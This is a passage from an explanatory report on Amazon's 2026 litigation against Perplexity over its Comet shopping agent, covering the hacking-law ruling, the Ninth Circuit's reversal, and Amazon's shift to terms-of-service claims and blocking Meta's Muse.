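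Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The loss she counted included the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The ban never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it on 16 March, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

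The central question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without Apple itself accessing the shop's website. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, since the pages went to the customer's computer first. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. The Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Amazon argued that its actions should count as Perplexity's.

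Each side had a precedent. The Ninth Circuit had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. A lower court had found no violation where BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user.

Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, found that neither case matched this one perfectly. The earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and the Assistant does more than passively collect data. On 4 August he concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win. The panel lifted the injunction. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.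 The panel also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had argued for this result and called it legally and technically correct. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation. They were concerned that a website could otherwise use a criminal law to control which software its visitors choose.

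Smith wrote that the ruling created no general law for AI agents. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, or whether Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to a case between Ryanair and Booking Holdings, in which a court held that a company can be liable for directing or inducing someone else's unauthorized access. Where an agent runs may matter a great deal. If the flight agent runs on the traveller's laptop, the ruling suggests that the traveller is the one visiting the airline. If it runs on a provider's server that contacts the airline directly, the provider lacks the central fact in Perplexity's favour. Airlines for America, the trade association of US airlines, filed a brief in the appeal.

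### From hacking law to terms of service

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers.

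*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's new approach as based on contract law. Smith had noted that his decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with customers. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a message that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions its customers accepted. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

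Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a service that presents itself as a sales channel. It is weaker for software that a customer uses to operate an existing account, since a restaurant doesn't normally choose which phone its customers order from. Requiring such software to identify itself would help a site manage traffic and investigate fraud. It would also let a shop block any agent that compares its prices with a competitor's, so developers have a reason not to identify their agents.

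At a hearing on 20 November in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon must still prove those claims.

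Enforcing terms of service could shift the dispute to customers. IAPP notes that Amazon suspended the accounts of people who used the agent, then reversed that decision, though action against users may have been the more appropriate legal remedy because a principal is normally responsible for an agent's conduct. An airline with similar terms could close the traveller's account for using a tool the traveller assumed was an ordinary browser, and the traveller might lose access to a paid ticket.
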